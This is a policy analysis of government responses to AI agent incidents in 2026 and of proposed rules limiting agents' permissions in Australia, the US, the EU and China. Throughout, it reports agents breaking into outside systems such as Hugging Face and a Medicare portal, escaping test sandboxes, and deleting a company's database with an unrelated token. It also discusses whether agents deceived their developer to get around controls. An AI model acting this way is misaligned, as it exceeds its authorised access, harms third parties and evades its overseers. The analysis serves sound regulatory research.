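Surveys suggest that agent incidents are very common. AgentVault cites unnamed "industry surveys" for the claim that roughly 80% of organisations have encountered risky or unexpected behaviour from their agents. The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals that Dimensional Research conducted for SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. In that survey, 80% said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions, which could include opening the wrong file, and 39% said agents had got into systems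 they weren't authorised to use. Gravitee, which sells software for controlling agents' connections, later surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff and reported that 88% of organisations had had a confirmed or suspected agent security or privacy incident within a year.

Both sponsors benefit from a high number, and each respondent answered for a whole company. The survey question also makes a high number likely. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of doing something unintended in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. These surveys are decent evidence that minor failures are common, but almost no evidence of how many incidents would meet the harm threshold in the sample question.

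### How the harm compares

| Earlier incident | Harm | Nearest agent incident | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teale Data Center, 2002 | Data on about 265,000 state workers exposed | Medicare portal | No known personal records taken |
| TJX, disclosed 2007 | More than 45 million cards | Hugging Face | Limited private data |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million lost | PocketOS | 30-hour outage at a small company |
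| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Petrol shortages on the US East Coast | RubyGems | Four days without new sign-ups |
| Uber test car, 2018 | One death | None | None |

Nearly all the agent incidents did far less harm than the earlier incidents that led to rules. The Binance theft is the exception, with a loss almost 14 times Knight Capital's. But outsiders committed it, so it fails condition 1 of the sample question, and a government could respond by regulating cryptocurrency exchanges or sanctioning North Korea without mentioning agents.

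The agents at Hugging Face had enough access to do much more damage than they did. In its first statement, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", a judgement more about capability than losses. Legislators have sometimes acted on evidence of capability, but most of the disasters in the earlier case studies had victims who could complain.

### Warnings, or already a trigger?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot", and Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research used the same phrase at the Senate hearing. If that is right, the incident that forces governments to act is still to come. The low level of harm supports this view. Fischer and Presta find that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, and that none clearly met the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California, New York or Illinois law. Less damaging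 events may not change policy. In Switzerland, for example, only the three costliest of 13 major floods did.

On the other hand, the Teale breach did little known harm and still helped pass a law within four months. The Metcalf rifle attack led to a binding standard without causing a blackout. Both affected people or systems that officials cared about. The Medicare portal belongs to Australia's national government, which has already announced legislation in response to the incident there, even though it had no known individual victims.

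The sample question requires less of an incident than either view does. At least eight incidents appear to meet its first three conditions: PocketOS, Medicare, Hugging Face, the Gemini test, Meta's breach and Anthropic's three. Replit happened too early to count, and RubyGems would need firmer confirmation from OpenAI. If no access rule arrives by the end of 2028, the reason won't be a lack of qualifying incidents.

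An incident with more victims would probably still make mandatory access controls more likely, especially in the United States, where Congress passed no general security law even after breaches that affected tens of millions of people. No recorded case so far involves a business that gave an agent too much access and many outsiders who suffered serious harm as a result. The PocketOS deletion came closest, because it disrupted the rental firms that relied on the company's software. A similar mistake at a hospital group or a large bank would harm identifiable people, narrower permissions would be an obvious remedy, and a regulator would already have some power to require them.

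## How governments responded to the agent incidents of 2026

Governments responded quickly, without waiting for an incident with more victims. Two members of Congress introduced a bill seven days after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and Australia ordered a review on the day it told the public about the Medicare breach. These responses let us test the historical pattern on new cases. Kingdon's theory predicts that the first proposals will be ones somebody had already drafted, and the history of breach laws suggests that reporting duties will come before limits on access.

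### Australia

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, received OpenAI's warning email on 10 September 2026, but the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) dates Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's public announcement to 24 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) set the scope of a rapid review the same day.

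PM&C's *Terms of Reference* lists five topics: reporting requirements, coordination between agencies, AI companies' obligations to the government during an incident, whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents, and the security of government networks. It does not list how a developer should limit what its agents can access. It also states that the review will inform the AI Standards, the legislation the government had promised in July. The response to the breach was therefore linked to planned legislation from the start, and the review's questions were mostly about disclosure and punishment.

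The Australian government at first released only the 18 recommendations from its review, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. PM&C has since published the report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which finds that OpenAI told the government about the breach too late and in the wrong way. It also finds that the government's own procedures work well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one. The review plays down the direct damage and calls the breach a "galvanising opportunity" to prepare for something worse, which is close to what Kingdon calls a policy window.

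On 10 November, 47 days after the public announcement, the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Accepting them commits it to less than it sounds. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) has a title that treats the reporting duty as settled, but recommendation 3 only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Ministers went further than the review at this point. They announced a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and six obligations for AI companies, which So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists. (So also writes that the regulator already exists. It doesn't, and the government plans to introduce the necessary bill in 2027.)

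| Planned obligation | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | General duty or access rule, depending on the wording |
| Identify and reduce major risks from models | General duty |
| Notify the government of cybersecurity incidents | Reporting rule |
| Allow independent assessment of models | Inspection |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | General duty, with some disclosure |
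| Respond to changing standards and rules | Depends on the standards |

The last obligation could matter more than its vague wording suggests. Nevada's law requires businesses to follow whatever version of the payment card standard is current. If the Australian bill did something similar, a later standard on agents' permissions could become compulsory without another vote in parliament.

Comparing the government's plans in July and November gives some idea of what the breach added. In July, the government created an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department. Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that it would have no statutory powers, while opposition leader Angus Taylor said it would create more bureaucracy, SBS News reported. The consumer safety priorities that followed on 20 July covered privacy, workplaces and automated decisions by federal agencies, among other things,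 according to Baker McKenzie. By November, the plan included a regulator that could punish companies. Some of this change might have happened anyway, since parliament had set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, five weeks before the public heard about the breach.

That committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The advice came on day 18, and TSA had taken about as long after the Colonial Pipeline announcement to issue a binding directive.

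The reporting duty has little visible opposition. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support one. OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for how it handled the breach. California's notification bill faced much more resistance in June 2002, when mutual funds were concerned about postage costs.

The criminal proposals are less certain. Recommendation 8 only asks officials to consider the "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps. Australia has had the same kind of offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the crime, and guidance and courts define "reasonable steps". Those steps could well include narrow permissions. If so, developers might limit their agents' access for fear of prosecution, as listed companies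 limited ledger access because of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the offence itself would not require access controls.

An offence like this also discourages prompt reporting, because a company that reports early may be supplying evidence against itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 4, which suggests protecting developers who disclose incidents and near misses. The recommendation is modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" protection, which restricts how regulators may use what a company tells the government's cyber agencies about an attack. Lawmakers will have to decide how much punishment to give up for earlier warnings. The computer scientist Toby Walsh wants more punishment, arguing that AI companies are too rich for fines to work. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the June breach, and Albanese did not directly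 answer when a reporter asked whether the breach would have broken the planned laws.

Australia's other difficulty is that most of the companies it wants to regulate are American. The review recommends encouraging them to do research and training in Australia, partly "to maximise leverage". Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told reporters that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for advanced AI. But a condition on training models in Australia wouldn't apply to a model trained elsewhere, and an agent running anywhere can open an Australian government website.

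### The United States

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a "kill switch" bill on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and two days after OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, with fines of up to $2 million a day if they couldn't. In some emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model, and disobeying would cost the company up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

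The bill came two days after OpenAI's announcement. That is very little time to write two tiers of fines and a delegated rulemaking, so much of the text probably existed already. The bill's remedy, an order to shut down or "limit" a model, also only partly suits the incident. OpenAI took ten days to work out that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, and a shutdown order is useful only once somebody knows which model to shut down. An order to "limit" a model might narrow its permissions, but only for one company in one emergency.

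The Stop Rogue AI Act followed on 3 September, 49 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to Axios, NIST's standards under the bill would cover continuous monitoring of agents' actions, evaluations of their security and reliability, and tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep a machine-readable inventory of all their agents, and CISA would help federal civilian agencies apply the standards.

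Inventories and logs would not satisfy condition 5 of the sample question. NIST would quite likely add least privilege anyway, because its general catalogue of security controls has long included it. The bill also has industry support, including from Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and could gain customers if it passed.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would instead have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents and assess their security practices. The bill's effect on agents' permissions would depend on what those bodies chose to check, much as the effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on user accounts depended on the auditors' standard.

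On 29 September President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives, who signed a commitment to certain safety values. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the document sets out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should implement, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The commitment carries no penalty, so it fails condition 4. It may still have some legal effect, because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices and could pursue a company that publicly promised controls it didn't have.

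That same Tuesday, Hawley announced a liability bill, in which the Democratic senator Chris Murphy is also involved. The bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to anyone who uses an agent to commit crimes.

Recklessness is hard to prove. To win a case over the July attack, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May would help, but the staff who dealt with the July outage had missed their significance. At the hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to replace recklessness with strict liability for developers. Hugging Face would then need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused the damage.

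Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also have an older bill, first introduced in September 2025, that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of incidents such as loss of control. At the hearing, Blumenthal used the new break-ins to argue for it, as Kingdon would expect.

A court could act before Congress does. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and wants an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it broke such an order. But an advocacy group usually finds it harder than a breached company to show that it was harmed, and a judge may see less need for an order if OpenAI has already fixed the weakness.

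Like the Stop Rogue AI Act, the other bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027. Hawley and Murphy both won six-year terms in 2024, so they can reintroduce theirs. In the remaining weeks, the most likely vehicle is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Contractors that hold sensitive military information must already follow a NIST standard that requires least privilege and covers "processes acting on behalf of" authorised users. A sentence in the defence bill confirming that AI agents are such processes would, with almost no notice outside the defence industry, create a rule very close to the access rule in the sample question.

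The executive branch had acted much faster in June, over a different problem. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Roll Call's account supports the earlier finding that regulators move quickly when they can apply an existing power to a short list of companies. It also shows that an old power can be poorly suited to a new product, since the controls restricted who could use the models but not what an agent could reach.

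### The European Union

The EU had binding rules before any of these incidents. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models, and report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both the July attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement came just before that date.

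European officials have mostly defended these rules as sufficient, as the title of Soares's article puts it, and the AI Office has been looking into how OpenAI reported its incidents. Whether OpenAI had to report them at all is in dispute. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
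- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and its service recovered. The third item is probably the best argument for calling the attack serious, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law and the agents took some private data. That argument depends on whose data it was. The takeover of the German programming wiki had a clear European victim, but thousands of junk posts are hard to describe as serious harm.

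The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, strengthens the case for reporting. Under the code, signatories should send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August and emailed Australia, whose website the agent had entered, 29 days later. If OpenAI had treated the breach as covered by the code, the AI Office would have known by 17 August, more than three weeks before Australia did.

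The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened at that stage. OpenAI could argue that its unreleased model was exempt. The AI Office could reply in three ways. First, according to Roll Call, the agents at Hugging Face used a model that was already public as well as the unreleased one. Second, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although lawmakers wrote that limit with planned trials in mind, not escapes. Third, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that duties to manage risk start well before release.

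If the AI Office settles these points in favour of reporting, Europe will have a working duty to report test escapes without passing new legislation. That duty would not count under the sample question, because it does not limit permissions.

### The argument over new rules

Republican senators at the September hearing mostly opposed new rules because of China. Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind. At the start of the month, American officials had also pressed other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach. The November plans of Australia, a G20 member, suggest that the appeal had limited effect there.

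The competition argument is stronger against mandatory testing before training than against limits on agents' permissions. A developer that had to wait for government tests before each training run might lose months. A car-rental software company would lose very little if it had to issue narrower tokens to its coding agent, and that requirement would not slow the training of American models. China is also planning a mandatory standard on agent safety, so a requirement to limit permissions might not put American companies at a disadvantage.

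Others think existing law is enough. Ohm partly supported this view, telling the senators that the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and state injury law could both apply to agents, and that judges have adapted old liability principles to new technology for centuries. But he pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, because legislators wrote them for human offenders. Those laws are hard to apply to an agent that breaks into a portal while researching medical spending, because nobody at OpenAI asked it to break in and a court can't easily say what the agent intended.

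Civil claims also depend on the victim finding out. Services Australia could not have sued until OpenAI told it about the breach. This is a good argument for a reporting rule but a weaker one for access rules, which have to rest on the claim that limits would have prevented the harm.

The case for self-policing is that developers know their systems best and have strong reasons to avoid another scandal. OpenAI has added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet, a real control that no government had ordered. Democratic senator Andy Kim answered that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments that might be "empty declarations". OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach, which supports Kim on disclosure. OpenAI has also asked for a mandatory reporting system, so it is not really defending self-policing.

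### Did the responses fit the failures?

The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July for the American responses and from Albanese's announcement on 24 September for the Australian ones.

| Response | Days | Instrument | Would it bind anyone? | Would it limit permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran bill | 7 | Bill | Developers, if enacted | Only by emergency order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 49 | Bill for NIST standards | Mainly federal contractors, if enacted | Perhaps, if NIST includes it |
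| White House commitment | 75 | Signed promise | No | Not enforceably |
| Hawley liability bill | 75 | Announced bill | Developers and users, if enacted | Only indirectly |
| Australian rapid review | 0 | Terms of reference | No | No |
| Australian committee's advice | 18 | Letter | No | No |
| Australian package | 47 | Plan for a 2027 bill | Developers, if enacted | Undecided |

The first binding measure proposed was a power to shut models down, whereas the breach laws began with reporting. Reporting may still be the first measure adopted. Australia's proposed reporting duty has the support of the review, a committee with members from both main parties, and the company whose conduct prompted it. The security controls are further from adoption because nobody has yet decided what they should be.

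Most of the measures put duties on developers, as expected given that the year's best-known incidents came out of developers' own tests and training. The clearest exception is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which is aimed at organisations that deploy agents, even though its sponsors introduced it in response to Hugging Face and other testing incidents. Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored it with Lawler, complained that agents were loose in American networks and that nobody could tell who had built them. This describes Hugging Face's position in July fairly well, but an inventory of Hugging Face's own agents would not have listed OpenAI's. The Act's remedy suits a company that has lost track of the agents it runs, a problem that security vendors were already selling products to solve.

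The kind of failure seems to have influenced whom governments wanted to regulate, but they drew their remedies largely from existing measures: a testing programme from 2025, an offence borrowed from bribery law, and the inventories and logs of ordinary network security. The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, which narrower permissions would most clearly have prevented, had much less influence on either choice. If Australia's "security controls" do become an access rule, it will probably govern what a developer's agents can connect to during training and testing, so a small company could still give its coding agent a token that can delete everything.

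## Rules on agent permissions written without waiting for an incident

Three weeks before an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Chinese officials and companies met in Zhuhai and discussed a compulsory national standard for AI agents, whose subjects included how agents use system permissions. A government could therefore adopt an access rule without an incident forcing it to. The sample question could then resolve No even though a large country had made limits on agents' permissions compulsory. China is the furthest along this route. The European Union has a binding law that comes close to an access rule but has postponed it. Most other governments have published advice, which can become compulsory without a law about agents.

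### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued its Implementation Opinions on agents together with two economic ministries. The document, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, sorts decisions into three classes: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what an agent decides and to overrule it, and agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

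An agent booking a train journey on a phone might compare timetables by itself, ask before it pays, and leave the user to decide whether to hand over a passport number. This example is a guess at how the classes would work, because the Opinions don't assign specific actions to them.

The principle that an agent must not exceed its authorisation is weaker than least privilege. A user who taps "allow all" has authorised everything, so an agent that can then read every file on the phone complies. The PocketOS agent would have broken the principle by using a token from an unrelated file without being told to, but the principle would not have limited what that token could do.

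The Opinions also set no penalty or compliance date, so they fail condition 4 of the sample question, and "policy framework" describes them better than "regulations". They indicate that stricter rules are likely in sensitive sectors, where regulators will decide which uses of agents to permit and may require companies to file, test and recall their products. Agents for office work and entertainment will depend mostly on companies' own assessments and platforms' rules, so many everyday business agents would face lighter requirements.

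China's government also wants people to use agents. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027, and the CAC presents the Opinions as a way to carry out that plan. Officials who must meet that target have a reason to make any limits on permissions easy to comply with.

### The compulsory standard

The standard discussed at Zhuhai would have legal force. SESEC, the EU-funded office that follows Chinese standards, describes the meeting in *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, held it from 31 March to 3 April. The CAC had proposed the standard, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile was leading the drafting. The outline covers agents' identities, their use of system permissions and tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs, and emergency shutdown.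 The standard would apply to agents on phones, computers and wearable devices, and to cloud agents that can operate tools.

国家标准委 (2026), the national standards administration, dated its notice to ministries 27 June 2026, a few days before the 1 July approval date that SESEC gives. The project number is 20263116-Q-252, and the Q marks a compulsory standard. The project comes first in a list of 29 that also includes heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The administration allowed 18 months for it, longer than for any of the others, so it is due around the end of December 2027.

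Publication would count as adoption under the sample question, and it is scheduled for a year before the question closes. China published its compulsory standard on labelling AI-generated content about six months before it took effect, and a similar gap would put the compliance date for agents in mid-2028. After that, China's Standardization Law would prohibit companies from selling products or providing services that did not meet the standard. This exclusion from the market would easily satisfy condition 4.

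Condition 5 is harder to judge because the outline gives only headings. A clause on "system permission invocation" might require an agent to hold only the permissions its task needs, or it might equally require a pop-up asking for the user's agreement, which most people would accept without reading. The heading on human intervention is more promising, since requiring human approval before listed high-risk operations would satisfy the condition.

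At Zhuhai, TC260 was also considering a second standard, on how agents process data, which SESEC describes in much more detail. It would require an authorisation check each time an agent retrieved data or called a tool, restrict access to an approved list, and require two people to verify an action in some high-impact cases. These requirements are close to a standard access-control rule. But SESEC does not list this standard among the compulsory projects, so companies could probably ignore it unless its text were included in the compulsory standard.

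The scope of the compulsory standard is also uncertain. The standard concentrates on agents offered to the public and will give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a telecoms newspaper article republished by the state news agency Xinhua. It would cover a shopping agent, but probably not an unreleased model that a developer was testing on its own servers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly of that unreleased kind.

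Some people at the Zhuhai meeting objected that "intelligent agent" had no clear definition, that the technology was immature and that binding rules might hold back innovation. The lack of a clear definition is a practical problem. A definition that covers any program that uses a language model to operate a tool may include a spreadsheet that emails a weekly summary. If the definition requires a high degree of autonomy, companies can add a nominal approval step and say their product isn't an agent.

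Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts think American fears about runaway agents are overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit, access and running time. That view helps explain why Chinese drafts focus so much on permissions. The view looks less convincing since OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July.

### Were the Chinese rules a reaction?

China's interest in agents' permissions did follow two well-known products. In December 2025, ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into its operating system. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that the agent could see the whole screen and tap it as the owner would. One user found their bank balance showing on other devices logged in to Doubao. Banks couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

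Within days, the messaging app WeChat, the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay had blocked the phone, months before the government published anything on agents' access. The companies had commercial reasons too, since an agent that shops for users also takes traffic and data from the platforms. Industry contacts in Beijing told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding how to intervene.

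The other product was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers with access to their files and accounts. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* connects the Chinese measures to the spread of such agents since late 2025 and to security research that found stolen credentials, leaked company data and hijacked agents. TC260 drafted a practice guide for "OpenClaw class" agents (MLex, *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*). On 1 July it released a guideline with a more general title, on deploying and using agents securely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

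The compulsory standard could have been a reaction to the phone, since the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) proposed it within four months of the phone's release and secured approval within seven. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official begins with phone assistants and says that agents' high permissions have led to privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. But the official doesn't name a product or an incident, and the Opinions carry out a policy from August 2025, before either product existed. The newspaper article also calls the standard forward-looking.

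So the rules are partly a reaction to products and the arguments about them, and only slightly to harm. They would currently fail condition 7, because no official document cites an agent-caused incident as a reason for them. The drafters have until the end of 2027, so that could change before publication. The rules would count if an explanatory note cited a break-in from 2026 and showed that it had changed the text.

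Other Chinese documents are further from being binding. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026) describes China's first national standards for connecting agents to one another, which give each agent an identity code and credentials. The standards are guidance, but they are a useful first step because a system can't limit an agent it can't identify. In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which covers agents, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In November twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a "self-discipline" pact. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists its eight commitments, which include security and user protection but also faster deployment of agents. None of them sets a specific limit on permissions.

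### Europe's human oversight rules

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside research used the word "agent" for software. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps run critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery.

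Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. For an agent that assesses loan applications for a bank, this would require a working stop button and somebody competent to use it. It would not require human approval of each decision, so one employee might oversee thousands of decisions a day and look at very few of them.

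The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Apart from some police and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule requires human approval before a listed kind of action, as condition 5 describes, and EU lawmakers did not write it in response to an agent incident.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its security clause covers attempts by outsiders to change how an AI system behaves, for example by corrupting its training data, and has much less on protecting other systems from the AI. To comply, a developer might narrow the loan agent's permissions, which limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it could also rely on filtering the agent's inputs. Together the two articles impose general duties and contain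 one access rule. They would not cover an ordinary coding agent, since writing software is not on the high-risk list.

Technical standards may add detail to the Act's requirements. A company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the Commission is legally presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. If the cybersecurity standard required least privilege, most developers would find it safer to comply than to prove that another approach was just as good.

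Those standards were late, which is one reason the EU delayed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had moved the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and six days before the first duties would have applied. EU lawmakers had negotiated it well before the attack, so the timing was a coincidence, but the attack did not stop them from going ahead.

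The AI Act's first high-risk duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The first audits of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley came about three years after Enron's announcement. Writing rules before an incident gives drafters time to consult, which avoids some of the faults that Romano finds in laws passed after a crisis, but nobody is angry enough to defend the deadline when companies ask for more time. Drafters also have to guess which failures will matter. The AI Act's drafters concentrated on unfair decisions about people, and the Chinese drafters on consumer products, while the best-known break-ins of 2026 came from developers' own tests.

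### Advice from the United States, its allies and Singapore

NIST was also working on agents' access before the summer's incidents. In August 2025 it proposed a set of *overlays*, instructions for applying its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents, and in February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how an organisation should identify an agent and decide what it may do. The paper also covers agents that use an employee's login.

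In spring 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on adopting agents. They advised organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had released a governance framework for agents that January. Under the framework, companies should restrict an agent's tools and data from the start, and choose points at which a person must approve an action, especially one that can't be undone.

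None of this advice binds anyone directly. But the agencies recommend nearly the same controls, so a government that wanted an access rule quickly would have text to copy, as TSA did after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

American states have passed binding laws on advanced AI, but they cover disclosure and risk management. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the term "critical safety incident".

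The California definition is much narrower than the term sounds. The theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which for a cyberattack means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Only the last category might fit the Hugging Face attack. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exception might not apply, but it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its barriers. If incidents like this one don't have to be reported, the reporting laws will provide less evidence for later access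 rules than California's breach law did for other states.

### What financial supervisors expect

Bank and securities supervisors have an advantage over most of these bodies because they already have powers over the firms that use agents and regularly visit those firms. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that American and European banking regulators are looking closely at agents and at whether banks could recover from a serious disruption.

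In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that an agent might act without human approval or beyond what the user intended. It suggested that brokers monitor the agent's access to systems and restrict what it can do. The report creates no new duties, but brokers must already supervise their business, and the SEC's market access rule requires hard limits on orders sent to an exchange.

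In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk, including risk from agents, for all financial institutions. Institutions would have a one-year transition period once the guidelines are final. Breaking a guideline is not an offence in Singapore, but the authority may consider it when assessing an institution's risk, so banks that depend on the authority's good opinion will probably comply.

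### How advice becomes compulsory

Government purchasing is the most direct way to introduce such rules. American federal agencies must use NIST's catalogue of controls, and cloud companies must meet it to sell to them. Like the standard for military contractors, the catalogue's least privilege control covers software that acts for users and limits access to what "assigned organizational tasks" require. That wording is closer to condition 5 than the Massachusetts rule's.

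If NIST finishes its overlay for agents and the government requires its cloud suppliers to follow it, a supplier that gave its maintenance agent an unlimited token could lose its federal customers. The overlay would name agents and limit their permissions, and the risk of losing those customers would make it binding. It would fail only the requirement that an incident caused the rule, since NIST started the work in 2025 without waiting for one.

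China has already made a voluntary technical document close to mandatory for generative AI. TC260 published the document, a set of security requirements, in February 2024. Companies had to file a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the public, and the CAC expected the security assessment in that filing to follow TC260's requirements. The Opinions mention filing for agents in sensitive sectors, so TC260's July 2026 guideline could become close to mandatory in the same way, perhaps before the compulsory standard is ready. USITO (2026) lists two more draft guidelines from late July, on AI browsers and on how agents interact, that could be used similarly.

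Bank examiners can also press a firm to follow advice. An examiner who finds that a bank's agent can move money without approval may tell the bank to fix it, and the bank will usually do so without asking which regulation it broke. This route has become less certain in the United States, where two of the federal bank regulators proposed in October 2025 to reserve formal criticism mainly for problems that could cause material financial harm. Examiners might not recognize an agent's excessive access as such a problem until the agent makes a mistake.

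Courts work more slowly, and only after somebody has been harmed. In most negligence cases, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published guidance is evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the classic American example, the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios to receive weather warnings had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. No statute required radios and few tugs had them, but the court held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A court could reason similarly about a company that gave its agent an unlimited token after several governments had advised against it.

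In China, the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based test for software-based generative AI. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care that developers and providers owe. A provider whose agent acts alone would then have to take more precautions than one whose chatbot only answers questions, and narrowing the agent's permissions is an obvious one.

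Negligence law has gaps where agents have done the most damage. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and software contracts usually cap what a supplier has to pay. A rental firm that lost a day's bookings because of the PocketOS deletion might therefore recover very little. Hugging Face has a stronger claim because the agents entered its own servers.

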